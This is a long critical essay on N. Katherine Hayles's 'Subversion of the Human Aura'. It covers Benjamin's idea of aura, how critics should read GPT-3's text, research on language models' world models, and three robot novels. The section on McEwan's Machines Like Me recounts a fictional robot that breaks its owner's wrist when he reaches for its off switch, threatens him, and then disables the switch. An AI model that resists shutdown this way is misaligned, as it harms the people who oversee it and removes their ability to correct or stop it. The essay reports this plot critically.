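# N. Katherine Hayles's "Subversion of the Human Aura: A Crisis in Representation"

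## From the aura of the artwork to the aura of the person

*Subversion of the Human Aura: A Crisis in Representation* is an essay by the American literary critic N. Katherine Hayles, published in June 2023 in the journal *American Literature*'s special issue on critical AI. It is about what happens to the value people place on being human once machines can write, speak and look like them. Hayles takes the word "aura" from Walter Benjamin, the German critic who used it in the 1930s for the authority an artwork has because it exists only once, in one place and one tradition. She applies the word to people, using "human aura" to mean the special value they give to human subjectivity, along with the uniqueness, inner life and superiority they suppose it to have.

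Hayles trained in chemistry before she turned to literature. She lists a job as a research chemist at Xerox in 1966 and consulting work for an instrument company until 1970 in her curriculum vitae. She later held chairs at Duke University and the University of California, Los Angeles, according to the University of Oregon's profile *N. Katherine Hayles*. Her most relevant books here are *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) and *Unthought* (2017). The first, which won the René Wellek Prize for literary theory, is about how scientists and novelists came to think of information as able to exist without a body. The second is about cognition without consciousness.

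In her 2023 essay, Hayles first claims that machines that imitate people now threaten the human aura, much as film and photography once threatened the aura of the artwork. She then discusses GPT-3, a text-writing program OpenAI released in 2020, and argues that critics must read its output as machine text rather than ignore who or what wrote it. Next she tests the idea of a human aura on three novels about conscious robots, by Annalee Newitz, Kazuo Ishiguro and Ian McEwan. She ends by proposing to keep the idea of aura but extend it beyond humans.

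### Benjamin's aura

Benjamin was a German Jew who had left Berlin for Paris in March 1933. He wrote the second version of *The Work of Art in the Age of Its Technological Reproducibility* between December 1935 and February 1936. Hayles uses this version, which is the one Benjamin wanted published.

Benjamin starts with the artwork's "here and now", which no copy can have. A painting hangs in one place at a time. It ages, cracks and changes hands, and only the original object carries that history. Its authenticity is everything it can pass on from its origin onward, from its physical survival to its value as historical evidence, and its authority is the weight that tradition gives it. Benjamin calls all of this together the work's aura.

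A copy made by hand counts as a forgery beside the original, so the original keeps its authority. Photography and sound recording weaken that authority. A photograph depends less on the original than a hand copy does, because the lens can bring out things the eye can't see, through enlargement or slow motion. Photographs and recordings also bring the work to people elsewhere, so that an art lover can see a cathedral in a studio and someone can hear a choral work in a living room. The cathedral is physically unchanged, but its presence in a single place counts for less, and its aura, in Benjamin's word, "withers".

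He also describes aura in terms that have little to do with art, as "the unique apparition of a distance, however near it may be". His example is a person resting on a summer afternoon and looking at a mountain range on the horizon, or at a branch that casts its shadow on them. So aura is partly a way of perceiving, and Benjamin thought that ways of perceiving change with history and with the media people use. Zimmermann (2013), in *Aura as an operative concept*, counts him among the first to understand that media change perception.

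In this essay, at least, Benjamin does not mourn the loss of aura. The oldest artworks served magic and then religion, and he thinks the "authentic" work never quite lost this ritual role, because the worship of beauty is still a kind of ritual. Photography breaks with this, since a plate can yield any number of prints and it makes no sense to ask for the authentic one. Once authenticity no longer applies, art is based on politics instead of ritual.

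Benjamin had the politics of 1935 in mind. He thought fascists could easily use ideas such as genius, creativity, eternal value and mystery, and he wanted concepts that would be "completely useless" to them. He thought fascism let the masses express themselves, in spectacle and finally in war, without changing who owned property. Art without the cult could work against fascism. Cinema audiences judge what they see almost as experts do, and in some Russian films working people played themselves. He did not think this political change would happen automatically. The film industry was already building a cult of the movie star, which restored the magic of personality for profit.

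Hayles takes up Benjamin's example of the film actor. A stage actor performs for people in the same room, while a film actor performs for a camera and a microphone, before specialists who can interrupt at any time. An editor later assembles the performance from pieces. A leap from a window may be shot as a leap from a scaffold in the studio, with the fall filmed outdoors weeks later. Aura depends on presence, and "there is no facsimile of the aura", so when the camera replaces the audience, the actor and the character both lose their aura. Benjamin still sees some good in this. City people who spend the day giving way to machines in offices and factories can watch someone hold on to their humanity in front of a machine in the evening. This is part of what he means when he says that the most important social function of film is to set up an equilibrium between human beings and the apparatus.

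### The apparatus takes the person's place

Hayles adapts Benjamin's scene of a living person facing a machine in a studio. In her version there may be no person, and readers or viewers encounter a machine's output where they expect somebody to be. She calls this "an apparatus becoming the person" and gives chatbots, emotional robots and deepfakes (synthetic video or audio that shows people doing or saying things they never did) as examples. They call into question subjectivity, which she thinks humans arguably value above everything else.

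Hayles's wording is loose where she writes of simulations "invading" the territory of the subject and claiming a person's appearance for themselves, as if they acted on their own. Companies build simulations, and people decide whether to present them as human, but Hayles leaves those people out of this passage. She follows Benjamin in not treating the loss as purely bad. She says the upheaval could go several ways, "some of them liberatory, many not".

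Hayles calls the result a crisis of representation, by which she means that machines produce texts, images and voices that increasingly resemble human ones, while the machines themselves are still built very differently from human beings. Either condition alone would be manageable. A crude imitation fools nobody, and a close resemblance between two people is not puzzling, because both have bodies and grew up in the world.

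Hayles gives deepfakes only a few sentences. She writes that they look, walk and talk like the people they show, but come from processes with little or no understanding of the world those people live in. Her example is a 2018 video in which the comedian and director Jordan Peele imitates Barack Obama. This is an odd example of an apparatus that has become a person, because Peele did the voice himself and software fitted Obama's face to his words.

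Writing suits Hayles's argument better, and she discusses it at much greater length. GPT-3 is a large language model, a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The network combines these vectors through 96 layers of arithmetic. A mechanism called attention adjusts the numbers for each word based on other words in the text, so the network can connect a pronoun to a noun several sentences back. The last layer produces a probability for every token that might follow. After "the kettle is", the token "boiling" would get a high probability and "Tuesday" a very low one. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

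During training, the program also predicts the next token, this time in a piece of existing text. An algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the right token slightly more probable next time. GPT-3 has about 175 billion parameters. Hayles puts its training text at about 45 terabytes, with about 60 percent from an archive of web pages and the rest from other web text, books and Wikipedia. Because the program encounters only text and never the things it describes, Hayles says that it has a model of language but no model of the world. She therefore expects its text to break down in places where the words no longer match how things work.

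Some of the technical details are wrong. Hayles suggests that GPT-3 may be the largest neural network ever made, but larger ones had been built before the essay appeared. She also says in a note that Google has taken over OpenAI, which had not happened. Google researchers did devise the transformer, the network design that GPT-3 uses. She mentions ChatGPT once, as a free demo. None of this weakens her argument about aura, which depends only on how the model works.

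Hayles also follows Benjamin in a way she does not point out. He wrote that film trains people in the perceptions and reactions they need for life among machines. She calls GPT-3 a "training ground" for understanding an AI mind, and hopes that critics who learn to read its texts will learn something about the algorithmic systems around them. The parallel is close, since in both cases people practice with the same medium that unsettles them.

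### Copying a work and simulating a speaker

The comparison is weaker on what exactly loses its aura. A photograph of a painting copies a single original, but a GPT-3 paragraph about gardening copies nobody in particular. It imitates a kind of speaker, someone who writes competent English and seems to know about roses, and no individual gardener loses standing because of it. A prompt for a paragraph in the style of Mark Twain, one of Hayles's examples, comes closer to Benjamin's case, as does the Obama video, because both involve imitating a particular person.

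Even the deepfake fits awkwardly, though. Anyone who posts one as genuine presents it as a recording of the real Obama, which makes it a forgery, and for Benjamin a forgery leaves the original's authority intact. That holds only while people can tell the forgery from the original, and Hayles describes the newest fakes as virtually undetectable. If so, viewers have reason to doubt every recording, including the real ones. This is a serious problem, but it concerns evidence and doesn't make Obama himself any less singular.

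Hayles could find a reply in Benjamin. He thought film was the most powerful agent of the aura's decline, and film doesn't copy an earlier artwork either. What happens in the studio is not yet art, and the film comes into being only in the editing, already designed for reproduction. So the lack of an original does not by itself put machine text outside his theory. But the films he describes still have a living actor in front of the lens, whereas none of the many people who wrote GPT-3's training text performed the paragraph it produced.

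Fluent machine text casts doubt on the inference from good sentences to a person who meant them. Readers have always made this inference, and with a stranger's letter they had little else to go on. It comes with a belief that only humans can write like this. For Benjamin, uniqueness belongs to a single thing with its own history, whereas here it belongs to a whole kind of being. Hayles's "human aura" covers both kinds of uniqueness. It also includes superiority over other beings, which has no real counterpart in Benjamin's idea, since the branch in his summer afternoon example has an aura without ranking above anything else.

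### The persons already in Benjamin

Hayles presents the subversion of aura as having spread recently, "in the new millennium", from art objects to human subjectivity. But Benjamin had already given aura to persons. His comparison of film with the stage shows that the film actor has an aura to lose. In the same essay, he says that the cult value of images survives longest in the human face, in the portraits people kept of the dead and the absent, and that aura appears there "for the last time".

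Benjamin had discussed this at more length in "Little History of Photography" (1931), which is in the 2008 collection *The Work of Art in the Age of Its Technological Reproducibility*. He writes that the people in early photographs had an aura that gave their gaze "fullness and security". His explanation is partly technical, since the pictures have an unbroken range from the brightest light to the darkest shadow. It is also social, since the sitter belonged to a rising class and the aura had got into even the folds of his frock coat. Benjamin contrasts these pictures with a studio portrait of Franz Kafka at about six, in a tight, fussy suit among palm fronds, looking out with immensely sad eyes and none of that security. Faster lenses had by then eliminated the darkness, and after 1880, well over a century before GPT-3, photographers tried to simulate the lost aura by retouching their prints.

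Hayles transfers aura from artworks to people, whereas Benjamin's later essay "On Some Motifs in Baudelaire" starts with a relation between people and extends it to objects. *Aura and Time*, from AICA Japan, the Japanese section of the international art critics' association, quotes the central passage, in which Benjamin writes that a person who feels looked at looks back, and that to experience the aura of a thing is to invest it with the ability to look back.

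The film scholar Miriam Hansen examined the history of the term in "Benjamin's Aura" (2008), which Hayles cites only in her first note, for the full context of the word. Hansen argues that aura was never just a property of artworks, and that Benjamin narrowed the term for the reproducibility essay. She goes back to his notes on a 1930 hashish experiment, where he describes aura as a kind of ornamental halo around an "object or being". She also finds him inconsistent about aura's decline. Rhizome, a digital art organisation, summarises her as saying that he sometimes celebrates the decline and sometimes sounds nostalgic.

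So the chronology needs correcting, but part of what Hayles describes is still new. In Benjamin's examples, the camera comes between a person and the viewer, whereas a chatbot's reply has no such person behind it. The personal aura Benjamin describes also belongs to particular people at particular times, such as an actor on a given night or a bourgeois sitter around 1850, while the aura Hayles describes belongs to human beings in general.

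The Baudelaire essay raises a harder problem for Hayles, because it treats aura as something people give. When users feel that a chatbot is answering as a person would, they invest it with the ability to return their gaze. On this account, the chatbot gains an aura, at least for those users, and it isn't obvious that any human has to lose one.

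## How to read a text that a machine wrote

Anyone who reviews a book that GPT-3 helped to write has to decide whether the program's part in it matters. Hayles thinks it does, and her argument runs roughly like this:

1. GPT-3 learned from text alone, so it has a model of language and no model of the world.
2. People learn language together with a model of the world, which they get through their bodies and senses. This is what lets their words refer to things.
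3. GPT-3's text will therefore show, sooner or later, that the program doesn't know how the things it names work.
4. A critic who ignores where the text came from will miss these breaks, or explain them as if a person had written them.
5. So critics need methods that suit machine text.

The 2023 essay covers this in about two pages. Hayles makes the case more fully in *Inside the Mind of an AI* (2022), a companion essay in *New Literary History*.

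### The null strategy

The opposite approach, which Hayles calls the null strategy, is to read a text as if it made no difference whether a human or a machine wrote it. She takes the name from the null hypothesis in statistics, the assumption that a difference between two sets of data is just noise. Her example is the introduction to *Pharmako-AI* (2020), a book that K Allado-McDowell presents as a collaboration with GPT-3. Irenosen Okojie, who wrote the introduction, finds spiritual and ancestral wisdom in the exchanges, including GPT-3's half, and Hayles jokes that this makes the AI an "artificial guru".

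She grants that literary theory gives the null strategy some support. In "The Death of the Author" (1967), the French critic Roland Barthes described a text as a weave of existing writing and left the reader to make sense of it. If that is true of Balzac, it is even more obviously true of GPT-3, which has no biography to consult. In "What Is an Author?" (1969), Michel Foucault borrowed Samuel Beckett's question of whether it matters who is speaking. He explained that the names in his earlier book *The Order of Things* stood far more for the rules behind a set of concepts than for individual people.

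Barthes is better support than Foucault, who did not treat the speaker as irrelevant. Foucault asked what an author's name does, such as grouping texts together, shaping how readers take them and giving the authorities someone to punish. By the end he recommends asking where a discourse comes from, how it circulates and who controls it. Anyone who asked this about a GPT-3 text would quickly get to OpenAI, the training data and the person who typed the prompt. So Foucault is closer to Hayles's own position than she acknowledges.

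Barthes doesn't help Okojie much either, since a reader who has given up on authors has no reason to find a wise one in the machine. Hayles objects that the null strategy treats human writing as the product of a system and machine writing as the expression of an inner life. She thinks the French theorists always exaggerated the system's role in human writing, because no Renaissance specialist would lump Shakespeare, Marlowe and Webster together merely for writing in the same era. But she is really describing two different readers, a follower of Barthes, who sees no inner life behind any text, and Okojie, who sees one even behind the machine's.

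### Words that lead to other words

Hayles compares GPT-3 with a small child learning the word "cup". Someone points to the cup, lifts it to the child's mouth and says the word. The child comes to associate the word with a taste, a movement of the arm and the memory of who was holding the cup. Hayles borrows the term "index" from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce for a sign that regularly occurs with something else, as smoke does with fire. The child's early words are indexes of things, while GPT-3's words are indexes of other words. The program can connect "tree" with "bark", "leaves" and "roots" without any experience of trees.

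Hayles concludes that all machine text suffers from what she calls fragility of reference, which she says usually shows within a couple of paragraphs.

Hayles's first example is GPT-3's reply to someone who asked whether it was conscious. The program denied being a person, being self-aware or feeling pain, and then added: "The only reason I am responding is to defend my honor." Hayles takes this as a telltale break, because something that feels nothing has no honor to defend. She could not obtain the prompt, and she allows that it may have suggested the word, or that texts in the training data may link "honor" with answering an accusation. A reader using the null strategy could take the line as a deadpan joke.

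The reply is an odd example of fragile reference, though. Its last line contradicts the lines before it, but it gets nothing wrong about how any object behaves. To notice the contradiction, a reader needs to know what "honor" and "feel" mean, and could learn that from other texts.

The passage she quotes from *Pharmako-AI* has a different problem. Allado-McDowell writes of being lucky to live among trees with a clear view of the night sky, and the program answers, "I also see a lot of foxes, raccoons and deer." The false part is "I see", not the animals, and only a reader who knows what produced the sentence can tell. This is a strong reason to ask where a text came from, but the evidence lies outside the text, and fragility was supposed to show up inside it.

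Hayles noticed that the book is too clean. Allado-McDowell says that the passages in sans-serif type are GPT-3's exact words. In an endnote, Hayles calls this implausible because the usual fragility is "nowhere to be seen". She adds that certain repetitions suggest that Allado-McDowell wrote the passages or adjusted the prompts until the right reply came. (In the main text she still treats the raccoon sentence as the program's.)

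This makes her claim hard to refute. If broken text shows a machine at work and unbroken text shows that a person stepped in, no text can count against the claim. The suspicion is reasonable, since anyone can keep the best of twenty replies and throw away the rest, and the repetitions are separate evidence. But nobody can check it. Hayles cites the literary scholar Rita Raley's point that GPT-3 answers the same prompt differently each time, so critics depend on the word of whoever quotes it. A fair test would fix the prompts in advance and count every reply. Another of Hayles's endnotes describes something close to a counterexample. Katherine Elkins and Jon Chun of Kenyon College had an instructor grade two GPT-3 texts as undergraduate work, and the texts received an A and an A-minus.

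### How much the words mean

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller define meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages two islanders send each other. The octopus can manage small talk, but it can't help when one islander is facing a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. On this view, GPT-3's text means only what readers put into it.

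Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, thinks that "meaning is not all or nothing". He thinks it comes from a network of connections between a word and objects or other words. Someone who has read about bassoons but never heard one knows part of what "bassoon" means.

Hayles places her own position between the view that the program understands nothing about meaning and the view that it understands everything. In practice she sides with Manning. She adds the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term "umwelt", the world as a particular creature senses it. A neural network's umwelt consists entirely of representations, and its texts can have meanings there that differ from the ones people would give them.

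Hayles agrees with Manning, but he also says that language models "learn much about the world" from words alone. If he is right, a model of language already includes part of a model of the world, and the sharp contrast between the two in the 2023 essay becomes a matter of degree.

### Four reading strategies

Hayles suggests that critics reading a GPT-3 text can speculate about its source texts, compare its style with the prompt's, ask how it refracts ordinary human language, and look for ideological bias from the training data. She tries each approach on an example. Most of the examples come from the website of the writer Gwern Branwen, whom she calls Brandon.

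Hayles shows how to trace source texts using a GPT-3 joke about a cat named Bob, who searches Google and finds a shoggoth, an enormous shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft. She traces one line to an internet meme and another to Neil Armstrong, and explains that the punchline fails because nothing funny connects a cat with a shoggoth. This analysis works well. She then finds a sly joke in the Google search because GPT-3 supposedly uses "the very kind of search" to tell the story, but GPT-3 doesn't search for anything when it writes.

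Hayles gives 45 terabytes as the size of GPT-3's training text, but in OpenAI's paper, by Tom Brown and colleagues (2020), that is the size of the raw web download. Filtering left about 570 gigabytes. Errors like this matter more here than they would elsewhere because her method depends on describing the machine correctly. Her percentages describe how heavily training drew on each source, so books and Wikipedia counted for more than their size would suggest, which helps when guessing at sources.

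The second example is better. Branwen wrote a prompt in the voice of AI skeptics, and GPT-3 continued it with a long list of things computers will never do, while repeating the phrase "mere, unenlightened humans". It reads like a resentful servant mocking his master while pretending to flatter him. Hayles accepts that the text has this undertone but rejects the idea of a resentful speaker, because nobody is there to feel resentment. She suggests that the undertone comes from postcolonial writing in the training data, such as Gayatri Spivak's "Can the Subaltern Speak?". That is a guess, and science fiction seems at least as likely a source.

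Hayles illustrates how GPT-3 refracts human language with its continuation of an essay on useful writing by the programmer Paul Graham. The continuation describes a technique called "opposing", in which the writer makes a bold claim and then proves it wrong, "almost but not quite". Hayles finds this more sophisticated than Graham's point, but admits that it may not quite make sense, and connects this to fragility of reference. By this point in the paper, the term has become so broad that it covers almost any confused writing.

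Hayles's example for ideology is an exchange in which Ethan Plaue and William Morgan asked GPT-3 what it was hiding as an AI. Its output included claims to know everyone's thoughts and dreams, followed by doubts and talk of a God who never reveals himself. Hayles sensibly connects the claims to the mass of online writing about surveillance. But she also describes the program as hesitating and wondering whether its claims are fantasy, which is the kind of inner life she tells critics not to read into it.

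### What language models know about the world

Hayles treats GPT-3's lack of a world model as a consequence of how it learned. Researchers have since tested whether language models lack world models. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) offers a usable definition that doesn't require a body. A language model contains a world model if researchers can recover a relevant property of the world from its internal representations, and if those representations help cause its predictions.

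Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, used sentences about chilling a drink with ice, snow, fire or yesterday. Ice is ordinary, snow is unusual, fire is physically impossible and "yesterday" makes no sense. They recorded the network's internal numbers at the end of each sentence and averaged the difference in those numbers between, for example, probable and impossible sentences. This gave them a direction in the network's internal space, which they used to sort new pairs of sentences from other collections. Some of these sentences were impossible for other reasons, such as one in which someone is about to be born with two wings.

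In models with at least two billion parameters, the method did as well as judging by the probability the model assigned to each sentence, and sometimes far better. The sentences the method is based on are about equally common in ordinary text, so simple word counts probably don't explain the result. These models had learned something about what can happen, which is the kind of knowledge Hayles says they lack. The evidence that they use this knowledge when they generate text is still preliminary.

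Good predictions can also come without much understanding. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by Vafa and colleagues, describes a network that was trained on planetary orbits and predicted them very accurately, but the law of force that the researchers extracted from it was nonsense. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) adds that the law of gravity did not emerge even with 20 billion tokens of training data. The network was not trained on text, so these results tell us more about prediction in general than about GPT-3.

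Hayles has better support for her claims about bodies. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models rate about 4,400 words on scales that people had already used. For the word "flower", for example, the models rated how exciting a flower is, how much people experience it by smell, and how much they experience it through actions of the torso. The researchers then checked whether each model agreed with individual people about as well as people agree with each other. This held in 16 of 28 comparisons on scales unrelated to the senses or movement, 4 of 24 on scales for the senses, and 2 of 20 on scales for movement.

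Hayles would predict this pattern. But some of the gap can be closed without a body. The models that had also learned from images came closer to people on the visual scales, and *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which further training on human ratings substantially improved such judgments.

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 newer models on abstract nouns. The researchers asked for four properties or associations for each of 293 words and sorted the answers into types, such as emotions, sensations and plain word associations. The models gave more word associations and fewer emotions than people did. The best model's pattern of answers correlated with the human pattern at only 0.37, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97. When the researchers asked directly how strongly a word relates to emotion, morality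 and so on, the best model reached 0.76, compared with 0.89 for people. So a model could probably explain that honor involves pride and shame, but would be less likely than a person to mention them unprompted. A critic could look for this habit of association in machine prose, although it need not cause any errors in the text.

The best models now rarely make plain mistakes about everyday things. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) gave 18 models 544 short tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They developed the tasks from ones that some model had already failed. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to succeed every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a task. Errors in visual perception accounted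 for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Only 16 of the tasks test common sense and physics, so the results provide little evidence of how much a model can learn about the world from text.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) looks more closely at failures with images. Of 8,573 wrong first answers, 53 percent were errors of perception and only 5 percent were errors of abstract reasoning. On questions about what someone could do with an object, the models mostly misjudged size and fit, which people learn to judge by handling objects.

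This makes Hayles's prediction look dated. A couple of paragraphs from a current model usually won't reveal that a machine wrote them, and many of these models have learned from pictures as well as words. Her conclusion holds up better, because the raccoon sentence supports it without showing any fragility. The sentence reads well, but nobody saw those raccoons. As the breaks get rarer, critics will depend more on being told what wrote the text.

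### Cognition without a model of the world

In a later essay, *Cognitive Modes and Their Relation to Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Hayles still says that these programs have a model of language but not of the world. She gives better examples this time, such as finding a way through a space or working out how much a stack of coins weighs. But she now argues at length that the programs have real cognition. She defines cognition as interpreting information in contexts that connect it with meaning, which in her view doesn't require consciousness.

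Hayles gives five criteria: sensing, interpreting, responding flexibly, anticipating and learning. She thinks plants meet them. For example, if someone turns a young sunflower around at night, it adjusts to the new angle of the sun within a few days. She thinks a frog without a brain does not meet them. In 1853 Eduard Pflüger removed frogs' brains and put acid-soaked paper on their bellies, and the frogs still tried to wipe it off with a leg. When he cut off that leg, they used the other one. Hayles calls this inflexible, although changing legs looks fairly flexible.

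Language models meet Hayles's criteria with some adjustment. They can't sense the server farms they run on, so Hayles counts their training text as a "conceptual environment" that they sense instead. The learning criterion also has to be applied loosely, because ChatGPT's parameters stayed fixed once training ended and, as Hayles notes, it forgot each conversation when the session was over.

She uses the criteria against Bender and the critic Hannes Bajohr, who calls language models statistical functions. She says a program that used only next-word probability could never construct a proof or write working code. But a language model produces next-word probabilities, and the inferences she has in mind are part of how it calculates them. Her better point is that Bender and Bajohr underestimate how much that calculation can involve.

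The essay also weakens her earlier contrast between a model of language and a model of the world. She defines a model as a generalization with predictive power, and she says language models can predict how people will react to deception or criticism. Since people are part of the world, it would be more accurate to say that these programs have a partial, secondhand model of the world, which is good on what people write about but poor on what they know through their bodies.

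Some of the mistakes language models make don't come from lacking a body. In October 2024, Hayles asked ChatGPT 3.5 about Henry James's "The Figure in the Carpet", in which the narrator, an unnamed young critic, looks for the secret in the work of a novelist, Hugh Vereker. In one session the program called the critic Hugh Vereker and said that the novelist had no name. A body would not have helped it avoid this mistake, since both men exist only in words. Hayles suspects that the word "unnamed" confused the program, because literary critics use it almost as the narrator's name. The program may simply have mixed up two characters who appear together in nearly everything written about the story.

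## Three robot novels and the proposal to extend aura beyond humans

Hayles devotes most of the 2023 essay, sixteen pages, to three novels about conscious robots. Nobody has built such a robot. It would need the model of the world that GPT-3 lacks, or at least a way to construct one. It would have a body and senses, so it could learn what a cup weighs. But it would never have been a child, its emotions (if it had any) would not come from hormones, and it would not face death as people do.

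She doubts that artificial consciousness will ever be possible, though she doesn't rule it out. Her example of a possible route is SyNAPSE, a project to build chips modeled on mammalian brains, with a million electronic neurons each. (Other chips had passed the 5.4 billion transistors she gives as a record years before she wrote.)

A novelist who imagines such a robot has much the same choice as a critic reading GPT-3. The novelist can apply the null strategy and write the robot as a person with a metal body, or can work out how its mind would differ from a human one and what that would mean for the people around it. Hayles wants the second approach, and she uses each novel to test one assumption behind the human aura.

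### Self-ownership in *Autonomous*

Paladin, the robot in Annalee Newitz's *Autonomous* (2017), kills people for the International Property Coalition, which enforces drug patents. Paladin's society recognizes robots as equivalent to humans but also treats them as products. Because robots cost money to build, they owe about ten years of labor before they can become legally autonomous. In practice, Paladin may have to wait twenty years, and will more likely die before then.

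Hayles sets this against what the political theorist C. B. Macpherson called possessive individualism, the idea that a person is "essentially the proprietor of his own person or capacities" and owes society nothing for them. Macpherson found it in John Locke, who argued that every man is born owning himself and therefore his labor, which he can sell to acquire other property. Paladin is a counterexample to the claim of self-ownership from birth. If a conscious being can belong to a corporation from the day someone switches it on, consciousness doesn't make anyone the owner of himself, and there must be some other reason why humans can't be owned.

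A student called David gives the novel's official explanation, that humans are cheaper to reproduce than robots and so enter indenture only as adults and by choice. But a guide in a robot museum says that robot indenture "established the rights of humans to become indentured, too", and a character called Threezed was five when his mother sold him to an indenture school. The school went broke and auctioned his contract, and the next owner auctioned him again. Adults don't have much choice either. Anyone who can't afford a "franchise" can't apply for work, go to college or move to another city, so indenture is their only option.

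Locke's view is closer to the robot manufacturers' than Hayles notices. He also held that people are God's property because God made them, and the corporation claims Paladin on the same grounds. The novel's order of events is less convincing as history, since people owned other people long before anyone could build a robot. Hayles makes a related point in an interview with Damiani (2025), in *When We Became Posthuman*. She says that Locke's idea of self-ownership existed alongside slavery and indentured servitude, and cites Lisa Lowe's argument that the leisure of middle-class English people depended on the servitude of others. So Paladin's case doesn't destroy a protection that everyone once had.

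Newitz does more than the other two novelists to imagine a mind that isn't human. The robot Paladin can read fingerprints in a handshake, talk silently to sprinkler systems and store memories as files. Paladin also trusts certain people because of programs it can't inspect, so Newitz calls it "a user of his own consciousness" without "owner privileges". Only legal autonomy would give Paladin access to those programs.

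Eliasz, Paladin's human partner, ignores most of these differences. Paladin contains a human brain, officially just for recognizing faces, and when Eliasz learns that it came from a woman, he decides that Paladin is female and that his desire is therefore not homosexual. Another robot has already explained to Paladin that robots have no gender and that Eliasz is anthropomorphizing. Paladin agrees to be called "she" anyway, because it will let them touch each other again. Hayles thinks the mistake becomes a fact once both of them act on it. She also finds a little hope in the ending, in which Eliasz buys out Paladin's contract and they leave for Mars. But this makes Paladin's freedom another purchase, made by the man Paladin is programmed to protect.

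### The portrait in *Klara and the Sun*

In Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun* (2021), parents who can afford it have their children "lifted", a procedure that makes them more intelligent and sometimes kills them. The procedure has made Josie ill, and her older sister has already died. Klara, the narrator, is an Artificial Friend, a robot that Josie's mother bought to keep her daughter company. The mother takes Josie to a Mr. Capaldi to sit for a portrait. When Klara sneaks a look at the portrait, she finds a robot in the shape of Josie, not yet switched on. If Josie dies, the plan is for Klara to move into the robot and "continue" Josie.

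The plan to copy Josie fits Benjamin's idea of aura better than anything the essay says about GPT-3, because the copy has a single original. Benjamin thought that aura survived longest in portraits of the dead and the absent. Josie's mother wants a portrait of her daughter in case she dies, though this one would be a robot living in the family's home. Hayles sees the word "portrait" as a link between the two kinds of aura, and asks whether there is anything in a person that cannot be copied.

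In a speech quoted in The New Republic, Capaldi describes people who want to believe in something inside each person that is "unique and won't transfer", and says "there's nothing like that, we know that now." Josie's father, Paul, hates him, partly because he suspects that Capaldi is right. Paul has already been replaced once himself, apparently by an AI, when he lost his engineering job. Josie recovers, so nobody finds out whether the copy would have worked.

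When Klara looks at a complicated scene, her vision splits into boxes, and the mother's eyes may be cruel in one box and sad in the next. Hayles says this is a metaphor for Klara's feelings, not an accurate account of machine vision. So by Hayles's own standard, Ishiguro explores the difference between robots and people less than Newitz does.

### Superiority in *Machines Like Me*

Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me* (2019) takes place in an alternative Britain where the computing pioneer Alan Turing lived on and made advanced robots possible. Charlie, the narrator, buys one called Adam and lets his neighbor Miranda choose half of its personality. Charlie and Miranda become lovers. Then Adam sleeps with Miranda too, and says he can't help loving her because "I was made to love her."

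Hayles uses the novel to test whether humans are superior in intellect and morals. Adam scans the internet every night and soon knows far more than Charlie. He writes haiku about Miranda and predicts that most literature other than haiku will become obsolete once people and machines can share their thoughts directly. The haiku themselves prove little, since GPT-3 could also have written haiku about her.

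When Charlie reaches for the off switch on Adam's neck, Adam breaks Charlie's wrist. Adam apologizes, threatens to take off the whole arm next time, and later disables the switch. He explains that their friendship has passed the point where one of them can suspend the other's consciousness. Adam is claiming to be Charlie's equal, though he is much stronger.

Adam gives away money he has earned for Charlie by trading, and gives the authorities evidence that Miranda lied in court to convict a man who had raped her friend. Charlie then kills Adam with a hammer. Hayles leaves out these details and mentions only what the couple see as a "double betrayal", which makes it easier for her to speak of the robot's ethical superiority. Adam is more consistent than Charlie or Miranda, but it is debatable whether he is better, and Hayles herself calls his principles rigid.

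Charlie later takes Adam's body to Turing, who says he rather thinks he despises Charlie. Turing says that Adam "was sentient" and "had a self", and that it makes no difference what produced that self or who paid for it. The law doesn't punish anyone for killing a robot, but Turing hopes it will one day be a serious crime. Hayles writes "Hurrah for Turing" and concludes that conscious robots are in the same position as slaves and must have equal rights.

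Turing does not go quite that far in the speech she quotes. He suspects that Adam's mind was better than his own, but his case doesn't depend on this. He mentions dogs as another example of nonhuman consciousness, and hitting a dog with a hammer is wrong even if the dog is less intelligent than its owner. Human superiority, which the novel is supposed to test, therefore has very little to do with what Charlie did wrong.

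### What Klara is owed

Hayles says that Turing supplies the reasoning that Ishiguro "so blithely ignores". Once Josie no longer needs her, Klara moves to a utility closet and then to a junkyard, where she can't walk and spends her days going over her memories. Hayles considers whether Ishiguro wants readers to be angry about this, as many were about the clones in his *Never Let Me Go*. She doesn't think that would excuse him, because he never explicitly asks what rights Klara might have. She also thinks he presents the end of human uniqueness only as a loss, which leaves human superiority in place.

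Klara never questions her place, so an explicit discussion of robot rights would need a different narrator. Hayles calls the injustice of Klara's fate "obvious", so Ishiguro evidently conveys it without discussing it explicitly. The evidence that he treats the end of uniqueness purely as a loss comes from Paul, whose view isn't the novel's final one.

Near the end of the novel, Klara tells her old store manager that Capaldi was wrong to look within Josie for what made her special. Klara believes it was "inside those who loved her". Mind Matters (2023) quotes the passage, citing page 302, and The Christian Science Monitor's *‘Klara and the Sun’* quotes the same words and calls them corny but wise. Hayles doesn't mention the passage, although it answers her question about uniqueness. Capaldi might copy everything about Josie and still not replace her, because her parents love this particular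 girl.

Other readers have interpreted the remark similarly. Guanghui Shang of Jiaxing University argues that the novel presents a person's mind as including other people's feelings about them. An essay from 18Forty concludes that people become real through those who hold them in their hearts. Mind Matters more tentatively raises the possibility that Klara means something like a soul.

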